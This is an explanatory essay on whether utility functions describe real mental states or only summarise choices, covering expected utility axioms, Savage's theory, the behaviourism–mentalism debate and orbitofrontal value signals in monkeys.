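# Do utility functions idealise or describe the preferences human brains produce?

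## What is a utility function, and when does an agent have one?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what the outcome will be. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more. According to the standard theory, a rational agent picks the option with the greatest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The modern version of the theory dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive these numbers from preferences alone.

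Until the early 20th century, most writers used "utility" to mean a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain, and this older meaning still causes confusion. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes it from the meaning decision theorists now use, in which utility covers whatever motivates the agent, including moral commitments, cravings and concern for other people. A soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades may be maximising her utility in this newer sense without maximising her pleasure.

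### From a ranking to a scale

A preference is a ranking of options. People disagree about whether the ranking is a judgement in the agent's head or only a pattern in what the agent would choose, but the mathematics applies in both cases. An outcome is whatever the theory assigns utility to, such as drinking a cup of tea or getting home dry.

If someone can rank a finite set of outcomes from best to worst, with ties but no gaps or cycles, then it is always possible to assign numbers that fit the ranking, and many different assignments will fit. For a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, 3, 2 and 1 fit, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Economists call such numbers ordinal utilities because only their order is meaningful.

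Ordinal utilities are not enough for choices that involve risk, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first gamble. But if only the order matters, the 5 can be replaced with a 10. The averages are then 3 and 5, which favours the second gamble, although the person's preferences haven't changed. Economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that choices could support only an ordering. By the early 1940s, few economists still supported expected utility, according to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*.

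The solution was to look at preferences between gambles, an idea the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had in 1926 and von Neumann later rediscovered. A lottery, in the technical sense, is an option that yields each of several prizes with a stated probability. Suppose a woman prefers a bicycle (A) to a radio (B), and the radio to a mug (C). Her ranking doesn't show whether the radio is nearly as good as the bicycle or barely better than the mug. We can find out by offering her a choice between the radio for sure and a lottery between the bicycle and the mug. She takes the lottery if the chance of the bicycle is very high, and the radio if it is very low. At some chance in between, say 70%, she does not mind which she gets.

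Now set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. If she values lotteries at their expected utility, the lottery is worth

0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × u(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

She finds the radio exactly as good as the lottery, so u(B) = 0.7.

The same method assigns utilities to outcomes beyond the original three. Suppose she likes a motorbike better than the bicycle, and is indifferent between the bicycle for sure and an even chance of the motorbike or the mug. Then half the motorbike's utility equals 1, so the motorbike has utility 2. Suppose she likes a parking fine less than the mug, and is indifferent between the mug for sure and an 80% chance of the bicycle with a 20% chance of the fine. Then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(fine) = 0, so the fine has utility −4.

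We can use these numbers to predict choices that we didn't use to construct them. Suppose she must choose between an 80% chance of the radio and a 60% chance of the bicycle, and gets the mug if she doesn't win. The radio lottery has expected utility 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the bicycle lottery has 0.6, so she should take the bicycle lottery, even though it leaves her with the mug twice as often. If she firmly prefers the radio lottery, no utility function of this kind fits her preferences.

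The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. Someone else could start from 120 for the bicycle and 20 for the mug, and would arrive at the same predictions:

| Option | u | u′ = 100u + 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle (A) | 1 | 120 |
| Radio (B) | 0.7 | 90 |
| Mug (C) | 0 | 20 |
| 80% radio, 20% mug | 0.56 | 76 |
| 60% bicycle, 40% mug | 0.6 | 80 |

The two columns differ in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. On both scales the radio is 70% of the way from the mug to the bicycle. Ratios between the numbers themselves are meaningless, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. The same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. The numbers also can't be compared between people, because two people could share every preference, including those over lotteries, while one considers the best outcome wonderful and the other considers it merely the least bad.

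### The four axioms

The calculation relied on the assumption that the woman values lotteries at their expected utility, which Pareto's followers would not have accepted. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions, or axioms, on preference. In their statement below, X ≽ Y means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y, X ~ Y means that the agent is indifferent between them, and pX + (1 − p)Y is the lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise. The letters may stand for outcomes or lotteries.

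- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: the comparisons line up. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. For every Z and every p above 0, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.

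A further assumption, often left unstated, is that the agent cares only about the final chance of each prize, not about how many draws it takes to decide the prize.

The choice between the radio lottery and the bicycle lottery shows how these conditions determine a preference. Continuity guarantees that some chance of the bicycle, such as 70%, is as good to her as the radio. Independence then makes an 80% chance of the radio as good as an 80% chance of that 70% chance, which is a 56% chance of the bicycle. The other lottery offers a 60% chance of the bicycle. The alternative in both cases is the mug, so independence implies that she prefers the larger chance of the better prize. This argument doesn't assume that she maximises expected utility. In the general proof for a finite set of outcomes, we likewise replace every prize with an equally good gamble between the best outcome and the worst,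 multiply out, and compare the chances of the best. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome after these replacements.

The usual argument that transitivity is a reasonable condition is the "money pump". Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and now holds A. She should pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to swap B for A. She then has A again, but less money.

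Completeness is harder to defend. Many people could not say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty, and they are not obviously irrational. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, denies that rationality requires completeness. He thinks it is more cogent to require that a person be able to fill in her missing preferences without contradicting the ones she has. How demanding the axiom is depends on what one takes a preference to be. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, the difficulty disappears, because a person who faces two options will end up with one of them.

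Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would not accept any chance of death for $10, although the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. The independence axiom has the best-known violations, which the economist Maurice Allais identified in the early 1950s.

### What the theorem leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet these conditions if and only if there is a function u such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. They also proved that u is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Such results are called representation theorems. In one sense, an agent has a utility function whenever her preferences satisfy the axioms, just as a crowd has an average height whether or not anyone has calculated it.

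The proof does not address how the agent arrives at her preferences. A brain that multiplied values by probabilities could produce the required pattern, but so could a set of habits or an enormous list of instructions covering every pair of options. A rule that ranked lotteries by the cube of their expected utility would give the same choices, because cubing never changes an order. This is why the minimal claim about real people in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* is only that one can describe them "as if" they attached utilities and probabilities to the consequences of their acts.

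In the construction above, the bicycle got the higher number because she preferred it, so the claim that she prefers it because its utility is higher needs a further argument. In Bradley's view, the existence of the function neither explains nor justifies her preferences but "merely describes them numerically". He argues that there are independent scientific grounds for thinking that beliefs and preferences cause things, but none for thinking that utilities do, as something distinct from the preferences they represent. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise sets out the argument from the axioms to expected utility with a premise that the theorem does not supply, namely that the function the method recovers is the agent's true utility function.

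There may still be a real quantity behind the numbers. People measured temperature by the expansion of mercury long before they knew what temperature was, and they too had to assume how the hidden quantity related to what they could see. But even a real quantity might not be strength of desire. Suppose someone prefers £50 for certain to an even chance of £100 or nothing. Her utility function must put a bigger gap between nothing and £50 than between £50 and £100. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen objected that this confuses how much she values money with how she feels about risk, since she might value each £50 equally and simply dislike risk. Defenders of the method reply that nobody has said clearly what "value" means apart from choices between gambles. Bradley thinks that challenge has not been completely met, though he accepts the conceptual point that more than one factor may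 lie behind a preference.

### Beliefs on one side, tastes on the other

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent chooses between lotteries with known odds, but people seldom know the odds outside casinos. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge whether they apply that day. She has to rely on her credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Credences also make it harder to infer preferences from choices. A man who likes bananas better than apples may still take the apple because he believes the banana is made of wax.

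Ramsey's 1926 paper contained a method for recovering credences as well as utilities. Suppose the woman with the radio is indifferent between the radio for sure and a deal that gives her the bicycle if the home team wins on Saturday and the mug if it does not. The deal must then have the same utility as the radio, 0.7. Since the bicycle has a utility of 1 and the mug 0, her credence in a home win must also be 0.7.

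The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known version of the joint derivation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He distinguished states of the world, which the agent is unsure about and cannot control, from outcomes, which are what she cares about. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a walk in uncertain weather; the utilities in brackets are added here for illustration.

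| Act | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Stroll without umbrella | Very comfortable stroll (10) | Miserable wet stroll (0) |
| Stroll with umbrella | Comfortable stroll (6) | Comfortable stroll (6) |

Savage began with preferences among acts and extracted the credences first. If a person would rather stake a prize on rain than stake the same prize on a coin landing heads twice in a row, she thinks rain more likely than two heads. One of his axioms ensures that the answer does not depend on which prize is at stake. Another ensures that there are always events of smaller and smaller probability to compare with, such as longer runs of coin tosses. If she ranks rain above two heads in a row but below a single head, and treats the coin as fair, her credence in rain lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and longer runs narrow the interval as far as one likes. With the credences in hand, every act amounts to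 a lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method delivers the utilities. The expected utility of an act f is

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is the agent's credence in s, and f(s) is the outcome of f in that state. Savage proved that for anyone who satisfies his axioms there is exactly one such P, and a u that is unique up to zero and unit.

This gives beliefs and tastes separate places in the formula. If the walker's credence in rain is 0.2, going without the umbrella is worth 8 and taking it is worth 6, so she leaves it at home. If a forecast then raises her credence to 0.5, going without is worth only 5, so she takes the umbrella. Only her beliefs have changed, not her tastes. *Risk, ambiguity, and the separation of utility and beliefs* describes the view behind this division as one in which tastes are constant while beliefs change with new information.

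The separation works only if an outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state, and the economist Edi Karni has argued that preferences cannot establish this. *Probabilities and Beliefs* (Karni 1996) calls this assumption a tacit convention that Savage's axioms do not imply. Suppose the walker's real credence in rain is 0.2, but everything matters to her four times as much in the rain as in the dry. Her utilities might then be 2.5 times the ones in the table when it rains, and 0.625 times those when it stays dry. Going without the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 6.25 = 5, and taking it has one of 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 15 = 6. These are the same totals as for the woman whose credence in rain was 0.5, and the two of them would make the same choices among all acts. Infinitely many credence functions fit the same preferences in this way, and *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*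 concludes that nobody can test from choices whether Savage's probabilities are the agent's actual beliefs.

One repair is to describe outcomes more fully. Bradley's example is someone who prefers £100 to a case of wine, except when inflation is high. If "£100 when inflation is low" and "£100 when inflation is high" count as different outcomes, each can have a fixed utility. But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every pairing of states with outcomes, including an act that delivers "£100 when inflation is low" in a state where inflation is high. The mathematician Robert Aumann raised this kind of objection in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage replied that "a consequence is in the last analysis an experience", and so has the same value in every state. Bradley is not persuaded, because he would generally rather be amused than sad, but not if a close friend has just died. The philosopher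 Richard Jeffrey had already published a theory in 1965 that does not use Savage's distinction between states and outcomes.

The mathematics therefore leaves two questions open. The first is whether a utility function describes something in a human mind or nervous system, only summarises choices, or states an ideal that people approximate. The second is how a person's knowledge and beliefs should enter her utility. They could serve only as probability weights, form part of the description of outcomes, be something she cares about in its own right, or provide a standard for correcting her existing preferences.

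## Does a utility function describe a state of mind or only summarise choices?

A person whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman, writing with Leonard Savage, argued that economists need nothing more than this "as if". In their example, an observer can predict an expert billiards player's shots by supposing that the player knows the equations of motion, measures the angles by eye and calculates instantly. Nobody believes the player does this, but the predictions succeed because a player who couldn't somehow reach the same results would not be an expert. Friedman made this a general method for economics in 1953, arguing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions.

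Friedman's method leaves open whether anything in people's heads corresponds to a utility function. Behaviourists about preference hold that nothing needs to, because preferences and utilities only redescribe choices. Mentalists hold that they are real mental states that help to cause choices. The best-known recent defence of behaviourism is a 2008 paper by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, "The Case for Mindless Economics". In a review of the debate, Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, quotes their view that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in the paper:

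- Evidence: economists should test their theories only against evidence about what people choose.
- Content: a theory means no more than what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.
- Method: a theory should represent choices, ideally by treating the person as maximising something.

The claim about content is the most radical. Suppose one economist thinks a walker decides whether to take her umbrella by weighing probabilities, and another thinks she follows a habit learned from her mother. If both accounts imply the same choices in every situation, Gul and Pesendorfer see no difference between them that matters to economics.

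### Can a preference be a choice?

The same choice can come from opposite preferences. In *Preferences*, Guala (2019) imagines two men who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight. An observer who knew what each man believed could work out his preference, but behaviourists wanted to do without psychological notions such as belief. If they define beliefs by behaviour too, they must know each man's preferences before they can infer his beliefs.

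If preferring the vegetarian dish is the same as choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means only that she chose it because she chose it. Yet economists often cite preferences as causes, as Beck (2024) points out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose. In game theory, a player may prefer one result to another even though the other players decide which occurs. According to Moscati, critics have found such preferences in Gul and Pesendorfer's own model of temptation.

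These objections count against identifying preferences with choices, but they do little to weaken Friedman's method, since an economist can also treat people as if they had beliefs. Some behaviourists accept part of the point about beliefs. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, agrees that economists must describe the options as the agent sees them, but still treats a preference as a choice between options described that way.

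### Four alleged mistakes

Dietrich and List think that Gul and Pesendorfer's claims rest on four misconceptions.

Dietrich and List call it a misconception that a science's evidence base is fixed. Physicists once had no means of detecting the Higgs boson, and biologists once had no microscopes. Economists might likewise come to use verbal reports or measurements of the body and brain. This seems right as a general point about science, but a behaviourist could still stipulate that economics covers only choices, to distinguish it from psychology. Dietrich and List consider that ad hoc, though not incoherent.

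The next alleged mistake is to confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, a theory of choice could be about mental states even if choices were the only evidence for it. The comparison shows only that this is possible, so Dietrich and List need a further argument to show that economic theories are about mental states.

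They also warn against inferring that something does not exist because nobody can observe it. Nobody has seen an electron, for example, only the trail of vapour it leaves in a cloud chamber. This is probably the weakest of the four criticisms, because Gul and Pesendorfer's argument doesn't depend on that inference. Beck notes that a behaviourist economist can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean it as a report on her state of mind. She holds only that "preference" has a different, technical meaning in her work.

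The last of the four is the "maximisation dogma", the assumption that a good theory must portray people as maximising something. The economist Herbert Simon proposed instead that people often settle for an option that is good enough, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has developed theories in which people follow quick rules of thumb. Dietrich and List are right that nobody can rule out such theories without evidence. But the same theories pose a problem for their argument that preferences are real.

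### The argument for mental states

That argument starts from the way scientists provisionally accept whatever their best theories require, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Physicists, for example, believe in quarks because their best theory requires them. The best theories of individual choice all include something that plays the role of a preference or a belief. If economics is a normal science, economists should therefore provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

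Dietrich and List count beliefs and preferences as mental states because beliefs represent the world to the agent and preferences motivate her to act. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that anything that plays such a role is a mental state. Dietrich and List need only the weaker claim that playing such a role is a sign of being a mental state.

Moscati objects that this makes every construct in decision theory "real by fiat". He adds that economists do not agree on a single best theory. In theories like Gigerenzer's, people follow rules of thumb and have no preferences, so an economist who thought those theories were the best would conclude instead that preferences do not exist in the mind.

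Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, report that psychologists regard expected utility as a failed account of how people choose and have moved on to more successful ones. Dietrich and List can reply that a theory may describe real mental states in a simplified way, as a physicist's model simplifies a planet. They can also point out that several newer theories still contain preferences and utilities. But their argument supports belief in whatever the best theory contains, and that may not be the utility function von Neumann and Morgenstern derived.

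The dispute also affects how economists work. Dietrich and List borrow an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple politely takes the medium one. If the host removes the large apple before the guest chooses, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest may prefer apples that are not the largest on offer, or may prefer big apples but follow a rule of politeness. Either explanation fits both choices, and so do several others.

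Dietrich and List think a theory's content goes beyond what it implies about observed choices. Explanations that fit the same choices suggest different answers to the question "why did you take that one?" and may lead to different predictions about new situations. Friedman's method works best where situations stay the same. An expert who learned billiards by practice may play badly on a table with an unfamiliar slope, whereas someone who worked out each shot from equations would add the slope to the calculation.

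### Minds without brain signals

Dietrich and List reject the assumption that mentalists expect to find utilities in the brain. They agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not replace preferences and beliefs with descriptions of brain processes. But they think Gul and Pesendorfer often equate the mental with the neural, and so present a case for a "brainless economics" as if it were a case for a mindless one.

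Dietrich and List accept that the physical facts determine the psychological ones, but it does not follow that a physical explanation is always the best. Suppose a cat walks into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. It is far simpler to explain this by supposing that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen than by tracing the signals from its nose through its nervous system to its legs. The psychological explanation is also easier to adjust. If the smell came from the living room instead, we could infer that the cat would go there without tracing a whole new set of signals.

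A mental state may also correspond to many different patterns of brain activity that share no feature a neuroscientist would recognise. Someone can therefore hold that preferences are real without expecting any neuron or brain region to carry a signal proportional to utility. Failing to find such a signal would not refute mentalism. Brain data could still help economists choose between rival theories, and Dietrich and List welcome them for that purpose.

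### Coffee, tea and important meetings

The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes preferences to be mental states of a particular kind, which he calls total comparative evaluations. Someone who prefers A to B has judged A better after considering everything she regards as relevant, including her moral commitments and the likely consequences. On this account, a preference is closer to a judgement than to a desire. Hausman admits that satisfying the completeness axiom would be a "remarkable intellectual achievement", since a person would have to compare all the alternatives. Another philosopher, Erik Angner, objects that economists seldom treat preferences as anything so demanding. Moscati agrees, and says economists usually mean something more like a simple desire.

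Thoma argues that the preferences in decision theory cannot be ordinary desires either. Her example is her own choice of morning drink. On Monday she drinks coffee because she likes the taste better. On Tuesday she drinks tea because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her flatmate can easily explain both choices, but if he models them with just two outcomes, "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea", her preferences contradict each other. He cannot say she is indifferent, because on each day she would have made the same choice even if it had been slightly less convenient.

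To make her preferences consistent, he has to include the meeting in the description of the outcomes. For the model to work on other days, he must also include how much coffee is left, whether she is late, and whether she wants to impress a tea drinker in the room. The theory then requires her to have preferences between long combinations of circumstances, although on Monday she was half asleep and thought only of coffee. Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes to such combinations.

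A mentalist might reply that she must have weighed all these factors unconsciously, or her choices would not be so consistent. Thoma answers that people and animals can learn habits that keep their choices consistent, and that rats and pigeons often choose in ways that fit the theory. Thoma also argues that if some unconscious weighing takes place, it may lead directly to a choice, and we gain nothing by adding a finely detailed preference as a further mental state between the two.

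That extra state wouldn't explain much either. If a child swaps one trading card for another and says "because I preferred it", we still don't know whether the new card is prettier, completes a set or wins more games. The child's more general likes and dislikes explain the swap. Thoma concludes that the preferences in decision theory are best read as summaries of choices, from which we can infer the desires behind them. She extends this conclusion to utilities because they are assigned to the same finely described outcomes. She can accept that people have a rich mental life, and denies only that a utility function describes it directly.

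Thoma assumes here that a preference counts as a mental state only if it plays the role that desires play in everyday explanations. Beck thinks functionalists need not accept this. Beck also notes that functionalism is as general as behaviourism, because the same mental state can result from many different processes. Thoma's argument seems stronger against Hausman, who requires a person to have made the comparison, than against someone who counts as a preference any internal state that regularly leads to the right choices. But a functionalist who requires less of a preference also tells us less about a person's mind by saying that she has one.

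### Preferences as dispositions

Guala rejects both standard views. He treats a preference as a disposition that depends on the agent's beliefs. If Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio, he would go there in suitable circumstances, such as when he believes it is open. The disposition is distinct from any particular choice, and Tony still has it on a night when he eats elsewhere. Saying that he has this preference also does not specify what produces the disposition. Guala compares preference with fitness in biology, which is a single abstract concept even though very different traits make different organisms fit.

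The theory of choice applies to committees as well as to people. Suppose that three committee members rank three plans as follows.

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cal | C | A | B |

A committee can vote by majority for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. Its preferences are then intransitive, and the intransitivity comes from the voting rule. If one person had the same cycle of preferences, a psychologist would look for the cause in how she attends to the options or compares them.

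On Guala's account, the theory of choice uses preferences to explain behaviour, and psychologists explain why people have those preferences. Functionalists could agree with much of this, and Guala admits that the disagreement is partly about words. But he objects that functionalism misses what economists are arguing about. Functionalists wanted to understand the mind without examining its mechanisms, whereas the economists who want more psychology in their subject want to examine them because they think it will improve their predictions.

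### Describing people and advising them

The best interpretation may also depend on the purpose. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that mentalism is preferable for describing how people choose, but that the behaviouristic interpretation, which treats credences and utilities as mere representations of the agent's preferences, is indispensable for saying how they ought to choose.

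An example from Meacham and Weisberg shows why advice might be different. Jones has a glass of fine whisky in front of him. Given his real beliefs and desires, drinking it has the highest expected utility, but he pours it down the sink. His preferences may still satisfy every axiom, because they may fit the utility function of a more puritanical person. The axioms therefore give Jones no reason to maximise his real utilities. If his utilities are instead defined as the numbers that fit his preferences, obeying the axioms amounts to maximising expected utility.

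If utilities only record what a person would choose, decision theory can give her very little advice. Meacham and Weisberg object that anyone who has utilities in this sense maximises expected utility automatically, so she cannot disobey the instruction to maximise it. She can still be advised to make her preferences consistent. This helps if her preferences go round in a circle, but offers little help with a new kind of decision, such as whether to emigrate. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes a similar objection in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A mentalist can give more substantial advice, namely to do what best serves one's real desires in the light of one's real beliefs, but has to defend it without relying on the representation theorem.

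### Many functions for the same preferences

Even a mentalist cannot infer a person's state of mind from the theorem alone. Meacham and Weisberg point out that representing a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic doesn't make it one. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to bring it about, but he still prefers the course of action that keeps her safe. If we applied the theorem to his preferences, we would get his old credences and utilities. Such a mind may be impossible, but that would be a further claim about psychology that the theorem does not establish.

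Another problem, which the philosopher Lyle Zynda described in 2000, is that Savage's theorem yields a unique set of credences only if we assume the agent combines them with her utilities by the expected utility rule. With a different rule, different credences can produce the same preferences.

The walker in the umbrella example has utilities of 10 for a dry stroll without the umbrella, 0 for a wet stroll without it and 6 for a stroll with it. If her credence in rain is 0.39 and her credence in dry weather is 0.61, the expected utility is 6.1 without the umbrella and 6 with it, so she leaves it at home.

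Now replace each credence p with c = 9p + 1, a version of Zynda's example in Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. The new numbers are 6.49 for dry weather and 4.51 for rain, which are clearly not probabilities. If she multiplied them by the utilities and added up the results, she would take the umbrella. But suppose that she also subtracts each utility once, so that the value of an act is

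Σ [c(s) × u − u],

where the sum runs over the states and u is the utility of the act's outcome in state s. Since (9p + 1) × u − u = 9pu, every total is nine times the original expected utility, and the original preference returns. The last row of the table shows another of Elliott's alternatives, which uses multiplication in place of addition.

| Credence scale | Dry | Rain | Rule | Without umbrella | With umbrella |
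|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.61 | 0.39 | Multiply by utility, add | 6.1 | 6 |
| 9p + 1 | 6.49 | 4.51 | Multiply by utility, add | 64.9 | 66 |
| 9p + 1 | 6.49 | 4.51 | Multiply by utility, subtract utility, add | 54.9 | 54 |
| 10 to the power p | 4.07 | 2.45 | Raise to the power of utility, multiply | about 1,260,000 | 1,000,000 |

Every row except the second gives the same preference, and the same would be true for any other pair of acts. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. It is harmless for anyone who thinks that credences and utilities merely represent preferences. But a realist, who thinks that credences and utilities are psychological quantities in their own right, has to say whether the rows describe different minds or the same mind in different notation.

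Zynda suggested that only what all the alternatives have in common is real. Many philosophers have taken this to mean that only the order of a person's credences is real. She can think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it is. Meacham and Weisberg think more than the order is real. People can decide immediately whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would need longer to decide between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in confidence presumably helps explain why one decision is faster.

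Elliott defends a realism that keeps such differences but treats the first, third and fourth rows as the same psychology. He compares credence with length. If we lay a 2-metre rod and a 3-metre rod end to end, we add their lengths to get 5 metres. If we instead recorded each length as a power of ten, the rods would measure 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply to get 100,000 for the pair. The rods are the same on both scales, and multiplying on the second doesn't make addition meaningless on the metre scale.

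For two representations to describe the same psychology, Elliott requires them to share a structure. In the simplest case, this means three things:

- Credences and utilities remain separate factors, so that any permitted set of credences can go with any permitted set of utilities.
- A fixed rule translates each number on the old credence scale into exactly one number on the new scale, and back again. Another fixed rule does the same for utilities.
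- Under the new rule of combination, the translated credences and utilities always yield the same preferences as the originals.

A realist can change the numbers, the scale and even the arithmetic, but must hold fixed how credence and utility, as independent causes, jointly determine preference.

An alternative fails this test if it makes outcomes worth more in some states than in others. A walker who has a credence of 0.2 in rain, and cares four times as much about everything when it rains, can make the same choices as one who has a credence of 0.5 and cares equally whether or not it rains. For the second walker, a stroll with the umbrella always has a utility of 6. For the first, it has a utility of 3.75 in dry weather and 15 in the rain. No fixed rule can translate 6 into both 3.75 and 15, so on Elliott's account the two walkers have different minds.

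Attitudes to risk can produce a similar case. A third walker might be only 0.37 confident of dry weather, but give good outcomes extra weight and so choose as if she were 0.61 confident. On the standard interpretation, she differs psychologically from someone who is 0.61 confident and has no special attitude to risk. Elliott notes that one could instead treat her confidence and her attitude to risk as two components of what expected utility theory calls credence.

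If realists are right, there are facts about which of these walkers a person resembles, but we cannot learn them from her choices alone. We might learn them from other evidence, such as what she says, how long she takes to decide, or recordings from her neurons. An influential argument associated with David Lewis and Donald Davidson concludes that an interpreter who knew every physical truth could work out what any agent believes and desires, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute it in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*.

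## Do neurons carry signals that behave like utility?

If credences and utilities are real psychological quantities, recordings from neurons might provide evidence about them that can't be obtained from choices alone. Neuroeconomists, who study how brains produce choices, first use an animal's choices to estimate how much an option is worth to it, which they call the option's subjective value. They then look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with that estimate. Most of the detailed work is on monkeys, because researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people.

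A signal that behaves like utility would have to be equal for two options whenever the animal is indifferent between them, even if they have little else in common. If the signal also helps cause choices, changing it should change what the animal chooses.

### An exchange rate between two juices

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported such a signal in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. Their monkeys chose between two juices offered in varying amounts. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) explains that researchers can measure subjective value only through a trade-off, here between the type of juice and its quantity.

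Suppose a monkey likes juice A better than juice B, drop for drop. The researchers offer him one drop of A against different amounts of B. He usually takes the A if the alternative is two drops of B, and usually takes the B if there are four drops. At three drops, he takes each juice about half the time. One drop of A is then worth three drops of B. If value is proportional to quantity, we can price every offer in drops of B:

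| Offer | Value of the A on offer | Value of the B on offer | Expected choice | Value of the chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | 3 | 2 | A | 3 |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | 3 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 2 drops of A or 2 of B | 6 | 2 | A | 6 |

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of neurons:

- Offer value cells respond to the value of one of the juices on offer. A cell for juice A would fire at the same rate in the first two rows of the table and at a different rate in the third.
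- Chosen value cells respond to the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses. Such a cell would fire at the same rate in the last two rows, although the monkey gets six drops of B in one case and two drops of A in the other.
- Chosen juice cells signal only which juice the monkey chooses.

These variables explained the neurons' activity better than many others the researchers tried, including the total value on offer and the difference between the two values. The chosen value cells are the clearest evidence here for a common currency, a single scale on which the brain values different kinds of goods. Some researchers, however, argue that such activity reflects something other than value.

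Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe later experiments in which OFC activity also reflected how long a monkey had to wait for juice, how likely it was to arrive and how much effort it took to get. In one of these, by the neuroscientists Karli Watson and Michael Platt, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters. OFC neurons tracked the combined value of the juice and the picture, as measured by how much juice the monkeys would give up.

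Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered monkeys three juices in pairs and found that the offer value cells for a given juice responded to it in the same way whichever juice was the alternative. If the value of each option doesn't depend on the alternative, and the animal always takes the option with the higher value, its choices cannot go round in a circle, so they satisfy the axiom of transitivity. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that this may be why people and animals usually choose transitively.

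However, the juice whose value a cell signals can change. *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices* (Shi, 2021) describes an experiment in which monkeys chose between juices A and B in one block of trials and between C and D in the next. Neurons that had responded to the value of A were still offer value cells in the second block, but they now responded to the value of one of the new juices. If there is a utility function in the OFC, it does not have a permanent neuron for each good.

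Recordings like these also give researchers a reply to behaviourists, who hold that values only redescribe choices. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* argues that the recordings remove an old circularity, in which researchers could measure the values that supposedly explain choices only from the choices themselves. Once the activity of a group of neurons reliably matches the values inferred from choices, researchers can use that activity as a separate measure of value.

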